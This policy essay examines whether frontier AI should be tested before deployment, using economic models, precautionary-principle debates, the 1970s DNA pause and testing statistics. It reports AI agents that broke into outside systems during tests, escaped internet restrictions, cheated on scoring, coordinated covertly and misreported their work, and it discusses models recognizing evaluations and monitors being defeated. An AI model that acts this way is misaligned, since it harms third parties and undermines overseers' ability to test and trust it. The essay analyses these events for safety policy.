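Acemoglu and Lensman are more persuasive about companies' incentives. Companies that bear only part of the damage from AI adopt it too early, and sometimes in the wrong order. A social media platform, for example, could profit from AI-generated disinformation that seriously harms democracy. A single tax on AI would slow adoption without correcting the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that temporarily banning AI in the most dangerous sectors can be better than leaving companies alone. This finding is about particular uses of AI, so it supports rules for hospitals or power grids more directly than rules for releasing a frontier model.

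### Harm that appears only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how few sectors use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that they learn only by using it. The more widely they use a harmful technology, the more likely they are to notice the harm.

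Imagine 100 new technologies, of which 30 are harmful. Half of all sectors use each of them for a while. In Gans's model, this exposes half of the harmful ones, or 15. Of the 85 with a clean record, 15 are still harmful, so the chance of harm has fallen from 30 to about 18 per cent:

0.3 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.7) = 0.15 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 18%

The chance would be 4 per cent if 90 per cent of sectors had used the technology without incident, but it would still be 30 per cent if nobody had used it, no matter how long they had waited.

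The rule depends on people's ability to notice harm. Leaded petrol was in use for decades before governments acted on it. If use in half of all sectors exposed only one harmful technology in ten, a clean record would lower the estimated chance of harm from 30 to just 28 per cent. A clean record is also less informative when the technology keeps changing, because a safe year with one model is weak evidence about a successor that can do much more.

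Using a technology can be worthwhile even when people expect it to do more harm than good at first. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 1 a year and has a 30 per cent chance of also doing damage of 5 a year. On average, the first year of use produces a net loss of 0.5 (1 − 0.3 × 5). But if a year of use everywhere shows whether the technology is harmful, people can stop if it is harmful and continue if it is safe. The second year is then worth 0.7 on average, for a total gain of 0.2 over the two years.

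If people cannot stop, they lose another 0.5 in the second year, for a total loss of 1. In such cases, Gans finds that people who expect the technology to be beneficial should start more slowly, but people who expect it to be harmful may still want to use it a little to learn.

### The assumption behind the dispute

The two sides use almost the same arithmetic. In Gans's formula, the 0.5 is the share of sectors using the technology. If it were instead the chance that a laboratory test exposes a harmful technology, the answer would still be 18 per cent, but nobody would have to use the technology first. Gans calls learning from such tests "lab learning".

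The table extends the example with benefits of 1 and damage of 5. It shows the average result over two years, without discounting.

| First year | If people can stop | If they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| No use and no tests | 0 | 0 |
| Use everywhere | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Tests that catch half of harmful technologies | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Tests that catch all of them | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Use in 5% of sectors, if that reveals the truth | +0.68 | +0.62 |

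If people can stop using a technology, waiting for tests is better than immediate use only when the tests catch more than about 58 per cent of harmful technologies. If they cannot stop, waiting is better even when the tests are mediocre.

The assumption that nobody learns anything about a technology until it is used is too strong for AI. Developers have discovered during testing that their models could break out of test environments. But tests reveal less about harms that depend on how people react. Gans gives the example of schools, where AI could make students less motivated in the short term but offer them personal tuition in the long term. It would be far easier for a laboratory to measure whether a model helps someone make a weapon than to predict how a generation of students will study.

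Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is also too strong, because researchers learn very little just by waiting. A pause is useful only if they spend it studying the system, so anyone who argues for a pause should also say who will test the system and how.

### Learning from a small trial

The compromise in the last row of the table gives nearly the same result as perfect tests. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

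In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) turn this idea into a rule. A regulator first decides whether a developer can release a system widely or must try it on a limited group. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve a wider release or withdraw the system.

They assume that the first users in a trial reveal the most. If a trial with a million users would be certain to produce useful information, then in one version of their formula a smaller trial's chance of doing so is the square root of its share of that million. A trial with 10,000 users has a 10 per cent chance, and one with 250,000 has a 50 per cent chance.

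Companies sometimes run such trials when no law requires them to. Guerreiro and colleagues, for example, describe Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 as a way to learn about the risks before wider use. But a company has less reason than society to keep a trial small, because other people bear much of the harm.

### Liability or prior control

If people learn about harm mainly from use, a government could allow release and make developers pay for any damage. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that liability after harm does at least as well as a tax on technologies known to be harmful. The tax does at least as well as a ban on using those technologies, and a ban on use does better than a ban on research.

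Suppose each advance in a technology adds benefits of 10, and using the technology does damage of 15. Using it after one advance produces a net loss of 5, and using it after two produces a net gain of 5. A permanent ban would forgo that gain, but a company that had to pay for the damage would wait for the second advance before using the technology.

Another advantage of liability in this model is that it makes companies take account of harm that nobody has proved yet, because they might have to pay for it later. The tax cannot do this, but only because Gans assumes that governments will tax nothing until they know it is harmful.

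The ranking also depends on Gans's assumption that two advances are worth the harm. He accepts that the case for bans is stronger if they are not, which would be true here if the damage were 25.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell explained that liability is attractive when companies know more than regulators about the risks, and that it saves the cost of regulating companies that never cause harm. Regulation is better when a company could not pay for all the damage, or when victims would struggle to prove who caused it. AI developers know more about their systems than regulators do, but they may be unable to pay for a disaster.

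Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases a system with a one in a thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. Compulsory insurance could help with smaller accidents, but Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies.

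Liability can fail to prevent a risky release even when the developer could pay for the damage. Suppose a system will earn its developer $300 million and might do $10 billion of damage. The regulator puts the chance of damage at 10 per cent, so it expects a loss of $1 billion. The developer puts the chance at 1 per cent and expects to pay $100 million, so it releases the system. A higher penalty could correct for this optimism, but the regulator would need to know what the developer really believes. Compulsory trials avoid the problem because the regulator decides whether the system can be released.

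This is a good argument for prior control if the regulator is right about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues assume the regulator is right, since they judge every outcome by society's beliefs and not the developer's. An overly pessimistic regulator could block a safe system, and the developer could not show that it was safe by releasing it and accepting liability.

Governments can do both. A developer that has passed a test can still be liable for what the test missed, which gives it a reason to look for dangers that the regulator did not think of.

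### When the first failure is the last

Gans, who argues for learning from use, and Acemoglu and Lensman, who argue for gradual adoption, all assume that damage grows with the number of users. This is why a small trial does so little damage in the table. If a single use could cause all the damage, as with an AI system that helped someone release a deadly virus, a small trial would offer much less protection.

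If using the harmful technology in 5 per cent of sectors did the full damage of 5 in both years, the trial in the last row would lose about 2.2 on average instead of gaining 0.6. It would still show whether the technology was harmful, but too late to prevent that damage.

Gans focuses on job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he regards as similar to harms from earlier technologies. His argument is strong for these three harms, because people can usually respond to an early failure. It is much weaker for catastrophic risks, for which developers need evidence from tests or from weaker systems.

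### How much risk of extinction is worth taking?

If AI could kill everyone, the choice between waiting and learning from use depends on how much risk AI's benefits would justify. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) studies this question.

Jones first imagines that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what the average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they value staying alive more compared with getting even richer. They should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches ten, because the loss from a 1 per cent risk of death then equals the gain from 10 per cent growth.

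How long they should continue depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. If every doubling of consumption is equally good, they should continue for 40 years. They would then face a one in three chance of extinction, but would be 55 times richer if they survived. If the value of extra money falls faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a 57 per cent rise in consumption and a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

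In a second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. The table shows the highest extinction risk they should accept. A higher number in the first column means that the value of extra money falls faster as people get richer.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
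| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The sharp fall in the 10 per cent growth column comes from a limit on how much money can improve a life. When risk aversion is 2, a year of life has a value of

7 − 1 ÷ consumption

where today's consumption is 1. A year is therefore worth 6 today and could never be worth more than 7, even with infinite wealth. Nobody should take a large risk of losing 6 to gain at most 1. When risk aversion is 1, there is no such limit, so a large enough fortune can justify almost any gamble.

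Longer lives are different because both the gain and the possible loss are years of life. In the model, if AI halved the death rate, life expectancy would rise from 100 to 200 years, and even cautious people should accept a risk of more than one in four.

A government cannot decide what to do from these figures alone, because nobody knows the true risk or how much AI would lengthen lives. The figures also vary between people. Jones expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people, since extra money would help them more. In slides from 2025, he wonders whether entrepreneurs are less risk-averse than most people, which would be another reason not to leave the decision to developers.

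More importantly for controls before deployment, Jones leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer, though he says this may be the best choice. His second model can be extended to include it. Suppose risk aversion is 2 and the risk of extinction is 4 per cent, which is low enough to accept. Waiting a year would still be better if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.12 percentage points. If the AI would also halve the death rate, the reduction would have to be about 0.6 points.

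### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before scientists are certain about it. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote a stronger version, the Wingspread Statement, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, much as a demand for "proven" controls puts it on AI developers.

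The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including precautions themselves. A regulator that delays a new drug protects some patients from side effects but may leave others to die of the disease. Sunstein thought the principle seems helpful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Similarly, someone who wants to keep a medical AI system out of hospitals until it is proven safe should also count the patients whom doctors misdiagnose without it.

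This is a strong objection to demanding proof of safety for every AI system. It does not apply to the Rio version, which is only the claim that uncertainty is a bad excuse for inaction. Sunstein himself supported special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm, as long as governments consider what the precautions cost.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to define when people should simply avoid the worst outcome. That outcome must be realistic and unacceptable, and people must have no reliable probabilities and care little about what they could gain by taking the risk. Extinction from AI plausibly meets most of these conditions, although some dispute that it is realistic. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Jones's cautious people meet it if AI only makes them richer, but not if AI also doubles their life expectancy.

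The philosopher Daniel Steel replied to Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that a precaution must itself satisfy the precautionary principle, so a government should not prevent one catastrophe by a method that could plausibly cause another. Three months of testing before a release would usually meet this standard. A permanent ban on advanced AI is harder to justify, because it could rule out defences against pandemics or other disasters.

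### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described another problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what needs changing. By the time the problems are obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

For example, Gans recounts that light-water nuclear reactors became the standard largely because the US Navy had chosen them for submarines, which attracted private investment. Heavy-water reactors were initially cheaper to run and probably safer, but light-water reactors had already become more established.

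A government that waits for harm to appear may be unable to fix it, but one that writes detailed rules early may regulate the wrong thing. Collingridge's solution to this dilemma was to keep decisions easy to correct. For AI, that could mean offering a model online before publishing its weights, or making sure a hospital can still work when its AI system is off.

Such measures can reduce the need to wait. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example with slower growth, half of the sectors are stuck with AI when the danger appears, and full adoption should take about 43 years by their formula. If only a tenth were stuck, it should take about 22 years. A rule that makes AI easier to abandon could therefore bring its benefits sooner.

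### The pause in genetic engineering

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some feared that the altered bacteria could escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. Compliance was voluntary, and scientists seem to have followed the request.

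In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safeguards that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into formal guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment and required weakened bacteria for riskier work, so that any that escaped would be unlikely to survive. The guidelines still prohibited some experiments.

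In the late 1970s, researchers in a high-security laboratory tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. As evidence like this accumulated, NIH relaxed the guidelines, starting with a major revision that took effect in 1979. Genetically engineered insulin reached patients in 1982, so the early restrictions did not stop the technology from becoming useful quickly.

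This is a good example of learning without widespread use. The pause was short and covered only a few experiments, and the rules that followed let scientists collect the evidence needed to loosen them. The case is weaker evidence that the controls prevented a disaster, because the original danger may have been very small. James Watson signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it and thought the fears were exaggerated.

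Frontier AI research would be harder to pause than recombinant DNA research was. A laboratory can keep bacteria in a sealed room, while AI models have already got out of test environments through computer networks. The biologists were also a small group, and many depended on NIH grants, so the agency could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. The guidelines did not bind private companies, which mattered little in 1976 because hardly any were doing the work. Most frontier AI research takes place in private companies, so a government would need a law to have the same influence over it.

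## Can tests before release show that a system is under control?

Every control before deployment depends on someone being able to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Tests can reveal that a system is unsafe, and they can put an upper bound on how often it fails under similar conditions. But nobody can yet show by testing that a very capable system is under control, and in 2026 several systems did harm while people were still testing them.

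### What testers learn from a clean record

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its tasks. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

which drops to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
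|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Three million trials are feasible if each is a short question that a computer can mark, but they would cost $30 million if each were a long task that costs $10 to run. Even after that many trials, a system that handled a billion tasks a day could fail up to 1,000 times a day.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. A developer might reach three million trials by running 3,000 scenarios 1,000 times each. If the scenario alone determines whether the system fails, the developer has only 3,000 independent trials, and the limit is 1 in 1,000.

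Testers must also notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily they can miss one. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organizations' systems. The search had overlooked some transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident only later, while collecting records for METR, the evaluation group. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The first search found about one incident for every 47,000 transcripts, and at that rate a tester who ran 1,000 similar trials would have had a 98 per cent chance of seeing no such incident.

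Finally, the limit holds only for conditions like those of the test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that agents could solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A test with a tight cap on computing power can therefore understate how dangerous a model would be when used by someone who can pay for more.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

A failed test is much easier to interpret than a clean record. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after poor results in its own tests. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also sometimes continued without asking permission,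 or used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

These faults are hard to separate from what makes an agent useful. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and stopping it from giving up too easily, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布下一代新模型GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined to give up than earlier models, so it might have scored better than they did on a test that measured only finished tasks.

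Testing worked in this case because it found a real problem, and OpenAI gave up a product launch the day before its annual developer conference. The company said the model had narrowly missed its standard, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

However, OpenAI set the standard and could have lowered it. Comparing a model with its predecessor is also useful only if the predecessor was safe enough. On the day of the announcement, AISI published a test in which that predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorized cyberattacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

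OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people want. The shelving therefore kept a worse model off the market, but it is weaker evidence that released models are safe.

### When a model recognizes the test

Tests before release may be a poor guide to how an AI model behaves afterwards, because the model may recognise a test and act differently, as drivers slow down for a speed camera. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

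Models have improved much since then. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, although the testers had tried to hide such clues. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than before of knowing it was in a test.

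A model's ability to recognize tests is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves. Suppose a model passes 10,000 trials but recognizes 90 per cent of them as tests. If it may behave well only when it recognizes a test, only the other 1,000 trials are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. If it recognizes every trial, the tester learns nothing about how it behaves in use.

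Cheating also makes results harder to interpret. AISI found in July that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that finds the answers without doing the task may get credit for an ability it lacks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the related worry that it is hard to know whether training has made a model better behaved or just better at alignment tests.

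Anthropic's four incidents involved the opposite mistake. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. A model that mistakes a real computer for part of an exercise can do damage it might have avoided if it had known the computer was real. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it applies to released models, as is normal in tests of hacking ability.

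### METR's review of Anthropic

Developers therefore combine tests with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) was unlikely. One step in the argument is that the models were very unlikely to have a severe and general misalignment that nobody had noticed. Anthropic bases this step on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests.

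Four reasons strengthen the case less if they could all be wrong for the same cause. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance of hidden misalignment, and each piece of evidence is twice as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is misaligned. Four independent pieces would reduce the chance of misalignment to 1 in 17, or about 6 per cent. But if all four depended on tests that a misaligned model could recognize, they might count for no more than one piece, and the chance would be 1 in 3. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

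METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

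METR's agreement is much weaker than a finding that the models were under control. It rests on the models' limited abilities, so it offers little evidence about more capable models and will probably stop being reassuring as models improve.

The review was also fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access to the company's data for a second review, on the danger of AI automating AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this review in November, but it covered models from mid-July, so a rule that depended on METR's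 judgement would have taken effect about four months late.

### Harm during the test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, used an unauthorized message board. According to the groups' full report, about 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

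OpenAI had not released anything at that point, so a rule that applied only at release would have made no difference. The incident also casts doubt on test statistics, because agents that share what they learn are not independent. Testing 1,200 of them can be equivalent to running far fewer than 1,200 independent trials.

Public testers had a similar problem. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), some agents acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By October it could resume most of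 its work.

AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Removing that access makes the test safer but less like actual use, so a good result is less informative.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) concludes that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now arise earlier, while developers are still building a system. The institute wants to develop shared technical practices with companies and does not propose to make them compulsory.

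OpenAI made similar changes to its own practice. After the break-in, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer, until it had tightened their security. It also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it, which moves the check from release to first internal use.

Even that comes after much of the training, so developers also need to monitor training itself. In September an OpenAI agent got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. 凤凰网 reports that a new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. By comparison, the events investigators examined in the Hugging Face case went on for a week. Those agents found their way of cheating in only four hours, so a daily check of the records could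 easily have been too late.

Fast monitoring limits the damage but does not prove that a system is safe. The September agent got out, and people learned about it only because the monitor detected the escape.

### Who should have to prove what?

A law that requires tests has to specify what happens when the results are inconclusive. It could let a developer release a system unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, or block release until the developer shows that it is safe.

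In a hypothetical group of 100 new models, 80 are safe and 20 are dangerous. Test results are never wrong but are often inconclusive. The table shows which models the public would get under each rule.

| Rule | Tests settle 50% of cases | Tests settle 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless shown dangerous | 80 safe, 10 dangerous | 80 safe, 2 dangerous |
| Release only if shown safe | 40 safe, none dangerous | 72 safe, none dangerous |

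With the weaker tests, requiring proof of safety keeps out 10 dangerous models and 40 safe ones. This is worthwhile if a dangerous model does more than four times as much harm as a safe one does good. The ratio is the same with the better tests (8 safe models for 2 dangerous ones), but the choice of rule affects only a tenth of the models instead of half. If the tests gave no clear results, that choice would determine whether all 100 models were released or none. Better testing therefore makes the burden of proof less important.

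The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. If developers may release any model not shown to be dangerous, they have a reason to avoid finding out whether it is, and outsiders may be unable to check. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but it cannot compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that under Britain's voluntary system, nothing guarantees action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. If developers have to prove safety, they have a reason to run tests and give outsiders access, but also to choose tests they expect to pass.

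Companies sometimes accept a version of this burden already. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by testing more and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI took these precautions without proof of danger, and did not abandon the model for lack of proof that it was safe. This is a sensible middle course as long as the safeguards match the danger that the company cannot rule out.

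Companies left to decide this themselves will reach different conclusions. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in the same month, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but the public had no common standard to check them against.

### Could anyone show that AGI is safe?

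Nobody today could prove that a system is safe, if "proven" is read strictly. One difficulty is defining "safe". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists missing definitions of acceptable harm first among the gaps in British law. Without a definition, a developer cannot know when it has proved enough, and a regulator could keep asking for more proof.

Suppose a government would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. By the 3/n formula, it would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show from experience alone that a system meets this limit. Running 30,000 copies of the system for a year would not be equivalent, because all the copies could share the same fault.

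Engineers in other fields with this problem, such as nuclear power, assess the parts of a system separately and combine the results. If two independent safeguards each fail less than once in 1,000 attempts, both should fail together less than once in a million. Showing this takes about 3,000 trials of each safeguard, or 6,000 in total, instead of three million. The calculation works for valves and pumps partly because they do not try to get past safeguards, but an AI system that learned how to get past one safeguard might use the same knowledge to get past the other.

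A developer could try to show that an AGI system is under control using three kinds of evidence: that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from causing one, or that it would not try to.

For the models of July 2026, METR found the most convincing argument for safety to be that they lacked dangerous abilities. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguments of this kind about hacking. But a developer could hardly make this argument about an AGI, so the best current argument for safety would fail when the risk was greatest.

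Evidence that a system lacks an ability could also go out of date within months, without an obvious warning. Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists meeting expected the relevant abilities to arrive piecemeal and thought that many existing benchmarks measured them poorly.

Safeguards are more promising because people can test them without trusting the model. Testers can have one model try as hard as it can to defeat a monitor and count how often it succeeds. AISI's staff have tested leading companies' monitors in a similar way. The result is reassuring only if the attacking model is at least as capable as the system the monitor will watch, and for the first AGI, such an attacker may not exist yet.

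Evidence that a system would not try to cause harm is the weakest kind. Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a more powerful system might resist human control. She thinks most company claims are too vague for outsiders to confirm or refute, so producing and publishing much more evidence is more urgent than checking them. Evaluators like her would benefit from that work, but her description fits the state of the field. The international network of government AI institutes finished its first guide to good testing practice only in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

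A developer could still prove something narrower, such as that a system is safe enough for six months of work on computers with no outside connection, under monitors that have held up against the strongest available attackers. A regulator could approve that use and ask for new evidence before the next step. A demand for proof would then lead to a series of limited permissions, with each stage supplying evidence for the next. If a government instead demanded proof that an AGI would be safe in every use, that would amount to a ban, and supporters should defend it as a ban.

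Many AI researchers favour caution, though perhaps only in moderation. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Asked to choose a priority, 77 per cent chose designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent chose pursuing AGI directly.

The question did not specify what balance was acceptable or who should have to prove it, so a researcher could choose the majority answer and still oppose every law on testing. The answers may also reflect doubts about whether AGI was near, since 76 per cent thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce it. Another result in the AAAI's own report on the survey bears more directly on the burden of proof: 70 per cent opposed halting research aimed at AGI until people could fully control such systems. That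 question was about research, not deployment, so someone could consistently want the research to continue but also want proof of control before anyone deploys the resulting systems.

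## Rivals, incumbents and the cost of delay

Someone can think powerful AI is dangerous and still oppose controls before deployment. Rivals may not wait, expensive tests may protect the largest companies from competition, and people may die while a useful system is still being tested. Exempting small developers deals with much of the worry about large companies. The worry about rivals is hardest to answer when a country with few frontier companies, such as Britain, acts alone. Whether a delay is justified depends on how many people would die because of it and how large a disaster it could prevent.

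### Would Britain lose the best models?

Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, opposes compulsory testing because it could make the country lose access to frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that Reynolds also thinks no country could pass such a law alone, because much of the race is between the United States and China. Officials worry more narrowly that a new regulator could make the AI Security Institute (AISI) lose its early access to American models.

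Britain has already lost access to American AI models without passing a law. In June 2026, US export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models suspended all access by foreign nationals, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The White House also blocked British officials from testing advanced American models, but had reversed that decision by October (Butcher 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Reynolds is right that losing access would hurt, but his argument also depends on a British law making another cut-off more likely, and the events of 2026 are no evidence of that.

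The government has not ruled out legal powers altogether. In October it proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Ministers may think companies will tolerate a rarely used power more readily than a duty to test every model.

An earlier dispute suggests that companies that leave a market over regulation sometimes return. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and clearer privacy information. Those changes were easy to make, so the case is only weak evidence of how companies would respond to tests that could delay a launch for months.

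### Getting rivals to accept the same rules

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replies to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This works if a company would lose more by leaving the British market than by meeting the terms. If a company makes £600 million a year in profit from British customers and a test costs £20 million, leaving would cost it thirty times as much as complying. But it might still leave if Washington forbade it to show its models to a foreign tester.

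Rules on market access are much less effective against models that people can get without buying them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. Parliament could stop hospitals and banks from using an untested model, but a criminal could still download it.

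That limits what a British law could achieve, but testing other models can still help. If the best downloadable model is nine months behind the best closed one, controls on closed models give people up to nine months to fix weaknesses that a newer model could exploit. This benefit disappears if downloadable models catch up.

Britain could reduce the cost to companies by using the same threshold as a larger market, such as the EU. A British law that covered the same models and accepted the same evidence would add little work. Governments would have to agree on what each test measures and trust each other's testers, which is difficult while testing methods are so immature.

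An international agreement could go further. The committee wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a convention on AI safety. In a parliamentary exchange transcribed in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister read out a letter in which AISI told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development.

A convention would need both the United States and China to join, because their companies develop most of the leading models. It would also need inspections. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre, but it would be harder for them to check that a company has honestly tested a model that outsiders have never seen.

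Countries that stay outside an agreement need a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. A similar AI agreement could allow sales of advanced chips only to members, or keep untested models out of members' markets. The chip restriction would require the countries that make the chips to take part, and the market restriction would require those that buy the most AI services.

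### How much ground does testing lose?

David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, makes the American version of the objection. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (the DMV is the American office that licenses drivers), Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks thinks an AI regulator would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, because China would not accept the same limits. Kahn replies that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's.

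China's 2023 rules on generative AI are a better comparison than labelling, which does not delay a dangerous model. The rules require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. Those assessments focus heavily on political content, so they show that China will delay a release for reasons it cares about, but not that it would do so to prevent a catastrophe.

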